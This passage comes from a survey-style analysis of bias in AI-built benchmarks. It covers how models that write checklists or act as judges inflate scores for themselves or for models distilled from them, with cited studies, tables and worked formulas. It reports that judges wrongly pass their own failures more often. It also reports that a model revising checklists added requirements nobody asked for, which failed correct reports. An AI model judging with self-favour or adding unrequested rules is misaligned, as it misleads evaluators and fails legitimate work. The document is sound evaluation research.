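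The training method also made a large difference. The 23.6% figure comes from students that learned to imitate the generator's answers. When the generator only chose the better of two answers for the student to learn from, the PLS fell to 5.2%, and when the student only had a few of the generator's answers in its prompt, the PLS was −2.7%. Mixing in data from other sources reduced leakage roughly in proportion, with no clear threshold below which it vanished. Smaller students generally showed more leakage than larger ones.

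The bias probably comes from style. Judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers when asked, but a small text classifier told the three students apart with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features but keep the content, the PLS for one pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming. In a separate test against human verdicts, telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce the bias, but a correction based on similar held-out examples cut it by more than half.

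Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on real leaderboards. They compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. This is weak evidence of leakage because it covers only three models and the two leaderboards differ in many other ways.

### What newer studies add

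The closest test with recent models found no consistent leakage. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these examples and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score the results on seven measures. If Sonnet 5.5 favored models trained on its predecessor's output, its scores should have exceeded GPT-6.1 Sol's by more as the number of training examples grew.

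No measure showed this pattern in both small models. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for the Granite student. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test could easily have missed a real effect. Every student was trained only on Claude's data, so there was no Claude-free student for comparison, and any leakage that was already complete after 1,000 examples would not have shown up as growth. The generator and judge were also different versions of Sonnet, and Li and colleagues had found a much smaller effect in that case than when the same model did both jobs. DeShong and colleagues add that GPT-6.1 Sol was an imperfect control because its scores were unusual on several measures.

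Other evidence suggests that distillation passes on values as well as style. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that student models picked up a teacher's leanings on questions of value even though they learned only from its answers to ordinary tasks. This happened with every combination of teacher training, task and student in the study. The result makes it harder to assume that a narrow set of training tasks keeps a teacher's preferences out of a student, though it does not show that a judge would reward those preferences.

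### What this means for a reference agent

Other labs may have trained their models on the outputs of a popular reference agent such as GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 also judges those models, as it does in OctoBench, this meets the definition of preference leakage. GPT-5.1 would appear independent because it is not on the leaderboard, but it would be related to the models through their training data.

The case is less clear if the reference agent only supplies trajectories or writes checklist items. Li and colleagues studied judges, so their results do not show that a model gains when the reference agent is related to its teacher. It could gain if the items reward habits it learned from that teacher. Items taken directly from a policy file leave less room for this than a reference answer that includes arbitrary choices.

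Training on some GPT-5.1 outputs does not necessarily give a model a large advantage either. The students in the main experiment learned from a single generator, whereas commercial models learn from many sources, and leakage fell as the generator's share of the training data shrank. If every tested model had learned about equally from the reference agent, their scores might all rise without much change in the ranking. The risk is greatest when one model has learned far more from it than the others.

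### Hard cases

**The evaluated model is a sibling of the reference agent.** One example is Claude Opus 4.6 on GISAgentBench, where the remaining risk is that it makes the same arbitrary choices as Fable 5, the reference agent. A benchmark builder should at least flag the sibling's score, and ideally check it against reference answers from another source.

An evaluated model trained on the reference agent's outputs may be more closely related to that agent than another model from the same family is, even if it comes from a different company. The distillation results suggest that builders should treat the evaluated model as related to the judge if the reference agent is also a judge. It is hard to tell whether a model was trained this way, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

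Suppose OpenAI's next model entered OctoBench. GPT-5.1 could not have seen the new model's runs when it wrote the items, so the conditions on exposure and timing would hold. But the new model would be a sibling of both the model that wrote the items and a judge, and it might have trained on the public checklists. A benchmark that was independent of all its tested models at launch can lose that independence without any change to its items, so builders need to check again for every new entry.

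MiniMax sponsors OctoBench and enters its own models in it. Those models have no known relation to the grader, GPT-5.1, but they are not independent of the people who decided what to test. Outside reviewers or tasks from a third party would help, whereas replacing GPT-5.1 would leave the same people choosing the tests.

In OctoBench, GPT-5.1 is both author and judge but is not itself tested. It can be independent of every tested model, because the definition concerns the grader's relation to those models, not to the author. GPT-5.1 may still enforce its own misreadings, and this becomes favoritism if models related to it or trained on its outputs tend to misread a rule in the same way.

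### The argument for leaving the grader out

The case for excluding a grader from the tested models rests on four premises:

1. A model's checklist items or verdicts carry its own tendencies.
2. These tendencies raise the scores of that model or its relatives beyond what their work deserves.
3. The rise is large enough to change how the models compare.
4. Leaving the model out of the tested set removes the distortion at an acceptable cost.

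Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checklist methods, cites research by Siro and colleagues which found that checklists from the same model were consistent with each other but differed considerably from those of other models. But a checklist author can have strong tendencies that don't favor any agent. If it writes too many items about formatting, for instance, every agent faces the same items, and the author's own model might be bad at formatting.

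The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, which needs separate evidence for authors and for judges. The evidence for judges is stronger. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four model families rated the same answers. On average, a judge from the answer's own family gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Answer quality alone cannot explain this gap, because all the judges saw the same answers. But the result is not evidence about authors, who influence a score without ever seeing the answer.

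Whether such a rise changes a comparison depends on how close the models' scores are. Awuni and colleagues note that 6.7 points exceeds eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0. On OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5 leads by about ten points in the share of tasks with a perfect result, so a moderate bias would not move it out of first place. On the average share of items passed, however, only 1.35 points separate third place from eighth, so a bias of 1.4 points in favor of the eighth-place model would lift it to third.

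Premise 4 makes one claim about how well excluding a model works and another about what the benchmark loses by doing so. Leaving out a model prevents it from raising its own score, but the distortion can still reach siblings and distilled models that stay in the test. Builders can exclude those too, but they lose more results each time. GISAgentBench loses only one result by leaving out Claude Fable 5, but it is the one many readers would most want to see. OctoBench has no OpenAI models, so it cannot show how they compare with Claude or Gemini. A rule excluding every model that had learned from the grader's outputs would go further, and with a widely used grader it might rule out much of the field. Builders also could not enforce it without training records that most developers keep private.

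## How a model that writes the test can raise its own score

A model that writes the checklist but doesn't decide the verdicts can gain an advantage only through the content of the test. This can happen in several ways, none of which requires an intent to cheat. The `parse_duration` task, with some invented additions, illustrates them.

A model that writes the checklist may turn its own habits into requirements. Suppose the model, when it works as an agent, always runs the existing tests before editing anything. It may treat this as normal practice and write the item "Did the agent run the test suite before its first edit?", although no instruction calls for it. The model will then pass this item almost every time, while a rival that edits first and tests afterwards will fail it, even if its work is just as good.

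A model that writes the test can also include only the requirements it identifies. If it misses that the type annotation rule covers helper functions, it will write an item that checks only `parse_duration`. When it does the task, it will probably leave its own helper unannotated too, but it won't lose points for this, and a model that does annotate its helpers won't gain any.

If the model writes the task as well as the checklist, it may word the request in a way that is clear to it but ambiguous to other models. The checklist's wording is less of a concern because the agent normally never sees it.

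Finally, a model that writes the test may repeat the answer key's mistakes when it takes the test. Suppose the project's documentation defines "1:30" as an hour and a half, but the model reads it as a minute and a half and writes an item requiring `parse_duration("1:30")` to return 90. When the same model takes the test, it is likely to make the same mistake and pass. A model that follows the documentation writes code that returns 5,400 and fails.

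### Why a few items can decide the ranking

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the benchmark combines the items. In an invented benchmark with 30 items per task, 24 are neutral, and both the author and a rival pass each of them with probability 0.97. The other six reflect the author's habits, so the author passes each with probability 0.99 and the rival with probability 0.80. The example assumes that no instruction requires what these six items check, and that passing one item does not change the chance of passing another.

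The average share of items passed (CSR) is then:

$$\text{CSR}_{\text{author}} = \frac{24 \times 0.97 + 6 \times 0.99}{30} = \frac{29.22}{30} = 97.4\%$$

$$\text{CSR}_{\text{rival}} = \frac{24 \times 0.97 + 6 \times 0.80}{30} = \frac{28.08}{30} = 93.6\%$$

The share of tasks with a perfect result (ISR) is:

$$\text{ISR}_{\text{author}} = 0.97^{24} \times 0.99^{6} = 0.481 \times 0.941 = 45.3\%$$

$$\text{ISR}_{\text{rival}} = 0.97^{24} \times 0.80^{6} = 0.481 \times 0.262 = 12.6\%$$

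The same six items produce a gap of about 4 points in CSR and 33 points in ISR. CSR adds the items up, so six out of 30 can account for at most a fifth of it. ISR multiplies the pass rates. The neutral items reduce both models' ISR by the same factor, so the author's ISR is (0.99 / 0.80)<sup>6</sup>, or about 3.6, times the other model's, however many neutral items there are. Even one habit item among 29 neutral ones would open a gap of 8 points in ISR, compared with 0.6 points in CSR.

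Most of the gap between the two models comes from the rival's loss. If all 30 items were neutral, both models would have an ISR of 40%. The six habit items raise the author's score by only 5 points but lower the rival's by 27. The author's score may therefore look normal even when the ranking is badly distorted.

A slightly more lenient rule would not solve the problem. If the benchmark accepted a run with one failed item, the model that wrote the test would succeed on 82% of tasks and its rival on 41%, an even larger gap in percentage points.

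The size of the ISR gap depends on the assumption that items are independent. Suppose instead that on each task a model either follows all six habits or fails all six items. The author follows them on 99% of tasks and the rival on 80%. CSR does not change, but ISR is now 48% for the author and 39% for the rival, so the gap shrinks from 33 points to 9. OctoBench's results suggest that real failures cluster in certain tasks and items, so the independent case probably overstates the effect on that benchmark. An all-or-nothing score still magnifies the bias when failures cluster, but by much less.

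### Shared mistakes in the answer key

The most detailed measurements of test-author self-bias come from question-and-answer tests in which one model writes both the questions and the correct answers. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

Raw scores on different tests are not comparable, because one test may simply be easier. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. If *R(M | T)* is this relative performance of model *M* on test *T*, the self-bias *B* is:

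$$B(M) = R(M \mid \text{test by } M) - R(M \mid \text{test by humans})$$

For example, suppose a model scores 66% on its own test and 50% on the human test, while the reference models average 60% and 50%, respectively. The model's relative performance is 1.10 on its own test and 1.00 on the human test, so its self-bias is 0.10.

The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, expressed as fractions of the reference models' average score. If that average is 60%, a bias of 0.103 is about six percentage points. Self-bias also varied with the method of writing the test. In a later set of runs, the mathematics figure was 0.121 with Yuan and colleagues' main method and 0.143 with a simpler one.

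The human benchmarks are an imperfect baseline. A statistical test suggested data contamination for two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Contamination raises a model's score on the human test and so hides part of its self-bias. It also raises the reference average, which makes the other models look more biased than they are.

Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately, by having the model supply only one part of the test each time.

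| Cause | What the evaluated model supplied | Bias, mathematics | Bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The answers to human questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | The questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Language style | A rewording of human questions | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

Each percentage is a share of the three causes' sum. In both subjects, that sum is larger than the total bias, so the causes must overlap and the split is only approximate. Human annotation would have been too expensive for the question-domain measurement, so OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions. This is not ideal, since two of the seven models were also from OpenAI.

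Still, wrong labels matter most. o3-mini rated about 12% of the models' answers as wrong. A model that wrote a wrong label tends to repeat the error when it takes its own test and get credit for it, while a better model loses a point for the right answer.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that this has to happen on average. Let *p<sub>i</sub>(y)* be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question, and let there be *T* models. If each model marks its own answers against a label that it produced in a separate attempt, the expected accuracy is *E*<sub>1</sub>. If the label comes from a randomly chosen model in the group, it is *E*<sub>2</sub>. The gain from self-labeling is *E*<sub>1</sub> minus *E*<sub>2</sub>, which works out as a sum over every pair of models:

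$$\text{gain from self-labeling} = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } i<j}\ \sum_{y}\bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2 \geq 0$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer identically. The true answer does not appear in the formula. Self-labeling raises scores because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models, whether or not it is right.

The result holds on average across the group, but individual models can be exceptions. Suppose a model is unsure about a question and answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If it writes the label itself, it will match that label in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. If a rival that always answers A writes the label, the unsure model will match it in 60% of cases, and so score higher on the rival's test than on its own.

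How much of this applies to a checklist depends on what the model writing it has to supply. It applies most directly to a benchmark like GISAgentBench, in which the reference agent produces the correct output. Pothuri and colleagues avoid this risk by not testing Claude Fable 5. The model that writes OctoBench's checklists mostly restates written instructions, which leaves less room for a wrong answer. OctoBench's reviewers found faults in fewer than 5% of the items they sampled, and only some of those faults would count as misreadings. The effect of shared errors is therefore probably smaller in OctoBench than in Yuan and colleagues' tests, although nobody has measured it.

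### Texts that suit the model that wrote them

Style accounted for only a small part of the bias in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but it can matter more when the model writes in a language it knows poorly. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this with machine translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of several translation directions. Most of these directions were into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba, Luo and Aymara. Each model then translated all the texts.

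To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu and colleagues scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate model that rates translation quality. In a second condition, the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations. In both conditions they ranked the three systems on every text and calculated:

$$\text{bias}(M) = (\text{average rank of } M \text{ on its own benchmark}) - (\text{average rank of } M \text{ on the others' benchmarks})$$

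Rank 1 is the best, so a negative bias means a model ranks better on its own benchmark. When Claude held both roles, its average rank was 1.12. Its average ranks on the benchmarks run by Gemini and GPT-4.1 were 1.56 and 1.78, which average 1.67, so its bias was 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
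| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models did better on texts they had written themselves, even when an outside metric, MetricX-QE, scored the translations. The gain was modest, between a tenth and a quarter of a rank, and Claude's was not statistically significant. Google developed both MetricX-QE and Gemini, but this should not matter much, because if the metric favored Gemini's translations in general, it would do so on all three sets of texts, and the subtraction would remove most of that bias.

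When each model also judged the translations, the bias grew significantly for all three, and each model ranked itself first. The increase was small for GPT-4.1, so most of its combined bias was already present when it only wrote the texts. The increase was very large for Claude, so most of its bias appeared when it became the judge. The two effects can't be treated as exactly additive, because the judge changed between the conditions. But the results show that an impartial judge does not make a model's own test fair, and that the bias is greater when the model holds both roles.

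Much of the test-writing bias seems to come from repetitive texts. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's repeated the same phrases. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Xu and colleagues picked the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied texts from each model's 200. With the varied texts, the bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. Because they chose the texts deliberately, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

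They also found that models avoid writing texts they cannot handle. When Gemini had to write a Bemba text together with its English translation, the translation error score was 2.7, compared with 8.5 when it wrote the Bemba text alone. The other two models' scores also improved, but by less. Similarly, a model that writes a checklist item for a complicated rule may cover only the part it understands.

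The bias was much weaker in languages the models know well. When the models wrote English source texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, it never exceeded 0.15 in either direction, even when one model held both roles. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models wrote and judged open-ended prompts like those people submit to Chatbot Arena. For Gemini and Claude, the bias was close to zero with English prompts but −0.39 and −0.18, respectively, with Bemba prompts. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a bias of about −0.2 in every language with published figures, including English.

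Most agent benchmarks use English and common programming languages, so the style of the request is unlikely to give its author much of an advantage. The experiment provides little evidence about habits or overlooked requirements, because a translation task has no checklist of steps. Its results suggest more reason for concern when leading models rank each other, because the distortion was greatest there. The three leading models ranked weaker open models fairly consistently.

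Not every study finds a bias. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had four models each generate a reasoning benchmark and tested twelve models on all four benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the one GPT-4o generated, and the study concludes that the choice of generator does not systematically favor any model family. But a model can gain from its own test and still score below a stronger model. A better check would be whether the GPT models came closer to Claude on GPT-4o's test than on the other three.

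### Requirements that nobody asked for

The studies by Yuan and Xu concern questions, answers and texts. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of checklist items with that of the judge.

Their main task has known correct answers. They invented 12 cloud computing environments, planted two security problems in each, and prepared 72 reports of the kind an agent might write after inspecting them. Twenty-four were correct, and the other 48 each had one flaw, such as a missed problem or an overstated risk. A report passed only if it satisfied every item on the checklist.

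A researcher's checklist of six items per environment passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while a checklist of twelve items written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4.2%. Both checklists rejected every flawed report. Replacing the judge with another Claude model changed these figures by no more than about four percentage points.

The difference arose because Opus's checklist required things the task had never mentioned. Several items required the report to recommend a fix, although the agent only had to describe the problems. Opus apparently treated such advice as part of a good report. The length of the lists was not the cause, since Opus's checklist still passed just 20.8% of correct reports when limited to its four most important items.

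A report had to pass every item, so a few unnecessary requirements were enough to fail almost every report. Asgari and colleagues note that ten items that each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports would together pass only about 60% of them, although no single item looks unreasonable. In real verdicts from twelve versions of the checklists, multiplying the items' pass rates within each environment predicted the overall pass rate to within two points. This means that failures were almost independent in this task, unlike in OctoBench. For another of Opus's checklists, allowing one failed item raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

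The effect also appeared in real data, but was smaller. On RAGTruth, a set of AI-written answers that people have checked for unsupported claims, a judge without a checklist passed 81% of the faithful answers. With a ten-item checklist written by Opus, it passed 41%. On SummEdits, a set of summaries, the share fell only from 91% to 77%. Opus's items lowered the pass rate most where they prohibited something the human annotators accepted, such as combining facts from several passages to answer a question.

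A checklist can be strict without being biased, since items that every model fails do not change the ranking. Asgari and colleagues could not measure whether a checklist favors its author, because they did not rank any agents and the models they used as authors and judges were all Claude models.

One of their experiments does suggest how it could. They had the model test its checklist by writing 72 sample reports, some meant to pass and others to fail. A judge's verdicts were as intended for at least 71 of them, yet only 5.6% of the real correct reports passed the checklist. The model had included its usual advice on fixes in the samples meant to pass, so the test did not reveal that the checklist demanded too much. A model that writes its reports this way would do well on its own checklist, while a rival that gave only what the task required would fail. But the model wrote these samples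 to test the checklist, so they do not show how often it would include such advice in ordinary work.

A checklist written by a person can have the same problem if a model revises it. Asgari and colleagues asked Opus to do four rounds of review on the researcher's checklist, looking for gaps and ambiguities. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one trial and 11% in another, mainly because Opus added items that required reports to include advice on fixes. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, the share fell to 64%. This matters for OctoBench, where an unnamed model helped review the merged checklists. Excluding the checklist author from the tested models is not enough if a tested model can add requirements during review.

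A drop as large as the one from 96% to 4% is unlikely in OctoBench. Its reviewers treated unstated requirements as defects, and the tested models passed more than 79% of the items on average, so few of the items can be impossible to satisfy. But writing the test still matters more than judging it. Judges from the same model family mostly agree on a clear yes-or-no item, so whoever wrote the item has already decided much of the result. The judge mattered far more in a test without specific items, where a report had to get the top mark on a general scale from 1 to 5. The share of correct reports that passed ranged from 12.5% to 79.2%, depending on the judge.

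### The missing experiment on agents

A direct experiment on test-author self-bias in agent benchmarks would have several model families write checklists from the same trajectories. The same judge would then apply every checklist to the same runs by the tested agents. If each model did better, relative to the others, on its own family's checklist, that would be clear evidence of the bias. No published experiment appears to have done this, though the existing studies each resemble it in some respects.

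*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) varied which model wrote the criteria and kept the judge fixed, but the task was to predict which images people prefer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, accuracy was 75.9% without criteria, 77.5% with criteria written by the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with GPT-5's, and 79.2% with Gemini's own. The choice of writer made little difference, but the study measured the judge's accuracy, and none of the models that wrote criteria had its own work graded. The criteria also only had to help predict a preference, so an unnecessary one would do less harm than on a checklist that a report must pass in full.

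In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) varied which model generated the data for an agent benchmark. The data consists of a simulated worker's emails, calendar entries and documents, with a hidden problem that the agent has to find and resolve. GPT-5's score for finding the relevant documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 when GPT-5-mini had generated the data, 0.88 with GPT-4.1, and 0.56 with Claude Sonnet 4. These scores could mean that GPT-5 has an advantage on data from its own model family, or that Claude wrote harder tasks. Results for a Claude model on the same three sets would help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison covers only GPT-5.

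The most informative data come from *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use online tools such as databases and price services. One model works toward a goal, and a model from a different family turns its successful trajectory into a list of required results, such as retrieving a year of share prices. A program then checks whether a tested agent produced these results. No model acts as a judge, so any advantage must come from the tasks and requirements. Many model families contributed tasks, and Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 of them. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts.

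For 17 of the tested models, the set included tasks written by a model from the same family. On average, these models scored only 0.5 points higher on those tasks than on the rest, but the gap varied greatly from model to model.

| Model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.2% | 39.3% | +8.9 |
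| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.7% | 46.3% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.1% | 52.0% | −7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic self-preference. Their data are consistent with this but not strong enough to establish it. Six of the 17 models are versions of Qwen, so one family has a large influence on the average. The published percentages also imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 faced only about 30 tasks written by its own family and MiniMax-M3 about 25, so a few results could change their figures considerably. GLM-5.1's lead is harder to dismiss as chance because it rests on about 114 tasks.

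The larger problem is that the two columns cover different tasks. If the GLM models wrote easy tasks, every model would score higher on them, and GLM-5.1's 25.5 points would not be evidence of favoritism. Claude's and MiniMax's low scores could likewise mean that their families wrote hard tasks. Yuan and colleagues' method of dividing by the reference models' average would correct for this. Kamiński and colleagues have published every verdict, so someone could do this calculation, but they compare each model only with itself.

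The evidence is also mixed on whether the requirements reflect the habits of the model that produced the trajectory. In an audit of 100 tasks, the researchers judged that the original trajectory supported 261 of 264 required tool calls and that all 261 were necessary to reach the goal, which suggests that the lists contain few arbitrary steps. But the scoring software replays recorded tool responses, so a call that the original agent never made usually returns an error. Human reviewers of one tested model's results would have passed about half of the attempts that the program failed. An agent that solves problems the same way as the original therefore has a better chance of passing, which could favor models from the same family.

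In this benchmark, such an advantage would have had little effect on the overall ranking. When Kamiński and colleagues rescored each model without the tasks its own family wrote, GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third, but the order of the 24 models hardly changed. This is mainly because no family wrote more than 18% of the full task collection. A benchmark with a single author lacks this protection because every task comes from the same family.

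## How a judge can favor its own model on a fixed checklist

A judge can favor its own model even when an outside author wrote the checklist. On the `parse_duration` task, a judge can wrongly pass item 3 by overlooking the helper function that lacks type annotations. This mistake doesn't favor any model if the judge makes it in every model's runs. But if the judge is also one of the tested models and makes the mistake mostly in its own runs, it gets credit that the other models don't.

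### Noise and self-preference

Suppose a model really satisfies a share *p* of the items. The judge wrongly passes a share *a* of the items the model failed and wrongly fails a share *b* of the items it satisfied. The model's score is then:

$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is:

$$s_1 - s_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - a - b)$$

With *a* at 20% and *b* at 5%, a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.5. Such noise makes models look more alike, and on a small benchmark it can reverse the ranking of two close models by chance, but it favors neither. A judge with self-preference treats its own model differently. If it wrongly passes an extra share *d* of the items that model failed, the model's score rises by (1 − *p*) × *d*. A model that satisfies 80% of the items gains two points if *d* is 10%.

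Judges' assessments of agents contain considerable noise. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judge models the full record of each run, along with tools to inspect the results, and compared their pass-or-fail verdicts with those of checking programs. The judges were right on about 71 to 76% of some 980 runs. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had judges look for errors one step at a time and asked people to check every error the judges flagged. People rejected 13% of the flags from the most reliable judge and 41% from the least reliable.

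Judges are more accurate on narrow, precise items. The twelve judges that Pombal and colleagues tested gave the right verdict on 81 to 91% of simple writing instructions. Even a 9% error rate could allow considerable bias if the errors favor some models over others.

### Where the idea comes from

In an early study of model judges, Zheng and colleagues (2023) listed "self-enhancement", a judge's preference for its own answers, among the judges' biases. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that this preference correlated with the judge's ability to recognize its own answers. Another proposed cause is that a judge favors text it finds easy to predict, even without identifying the writer.

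A judge's preference for its own answers is not a bias if those answers are better. To show bias, researchers need to know which verdicts are correct, but they usually don't, which is why they use a judge.

### A test with known answers

Pombal and colleagues solved this problem by using benchmarks whose items a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas." LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the researchers turned each hidden unit test into a checklist item that asks whether the code passes it, which gave them 5,685 items from 177 problems. If the judge says the code passes a test that it actually fails, the judge has made an error that can't be explained as a difference in taste.

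Twelve models from five families answered the prompts and then judged all the answers, including their own. The judge's instructions did not say which model had written an answer. For judge *J* and answering model *G*, the overestimation rate is:

$$O(J,G) = \frac{\text{items that } G \text{ failed and } J \text{ passed}}{\text{items that } G \text{ failed}}$$

A high rate does not prove self-preference, because a judge may be lenient with everyone. The researchers therefore divide the judge's rate on its own failures by its average rate on the failures of unrelated models:

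$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

If a judge wrongly passes 6% of the items its own model failed and 4% of the items unrelated models failed, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a ratio below 1 means the judge is harder on its own model. The average excludes other models from the judge's family, because bias toward them would hide part of the judge's bias toward its own model.

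The table gives the ratios for seven of the twelve judges, with 95% intervals in parentheses. HealthBench, in the last column, is a set of medical conversations without programmatic answers.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
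| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges have a ratio above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two of these results as statistically significant. GPT-5 failed only 32 items and, as a judge, wrongly passed seven of them, so its interval is wide. Some of the weaker judges could not have shown a high ratio. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. Because it passes nearly everything, its low ratio is weak evidence of impartiality.

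The bias is much clearer on LiveCodeBench, where most judges have a ratio significantly above 1. But a ratio does not show how many points a model gains. That gain, which can be calculated from the rates and counts behind the ratios, is the share of tests the model failed multiplied by the difference between the two overestimation rates.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Gain in own pass rate |
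|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | +2.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | +1.7 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | +2.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | +7.3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | −0.6 points |

GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio, but it gains only about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its gain is limited because it failed only 6% of the tests, which left few failures to overlook. Its ratio is high because it was so strict with unrelated models that even a moderate rate of overlooking its own failures was many times higher. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.34 but gains more than three times as much as GPT-5.

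### Are strong models' mistakes just harder to spot?

GPT-5 could have a high ratio without favoring itself, because a strong model's failures may be subtle enough to fool any judge, while a weak model's code often fails in obvious ways. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the answers by how often the twelve judges were right about them. If the difficulty of judging the answers fully explained the high ratio, the ratio within each group should be about 1.

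For GPT-5, the ratio was about 14 and 15 in two groups of difficult answers and 7 in an easier group. In the next group, where judges were right 80 to 90% of the time, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8 in the same four groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B was less consistent and fell to 1.1 in the hardest group.

In a stricter check, they compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (interval 3.1 to 12.8) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Much of the original factor of 20 therefore seems to come from comparing GPT-5's subtle failures with the more obvious ones of weaker models, though a ratio of 5.5 is still large.

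None of this shows why GPT-5 overlooks failures in its own code. It may recognize the code as its own and judge it more leniently, or it may misinterpret the problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it. The second kind of error resembles the shared mistakes in an answer key that Yuan and colleagues measured, and it isn't a preference in the everyday sense. The score is too high in either case, but hiding which model wrote the code could help only in the first.

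Some evidence suggests that judges favor answers they recognize as their own. The researchers asked nine of the judges to guess whether each answer was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.9 for their own answers that they recognized and 0.7 for those they did not. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Familiarity explained less, since the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still about 1.5 among the answers that judges found most predictable.

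The ratio on LiveCodeBench also rose with answer length, from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers to 5.3 for the longest quarter, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. This is a concern for agent benchmarks because a trajectory can be far longer than a single program.

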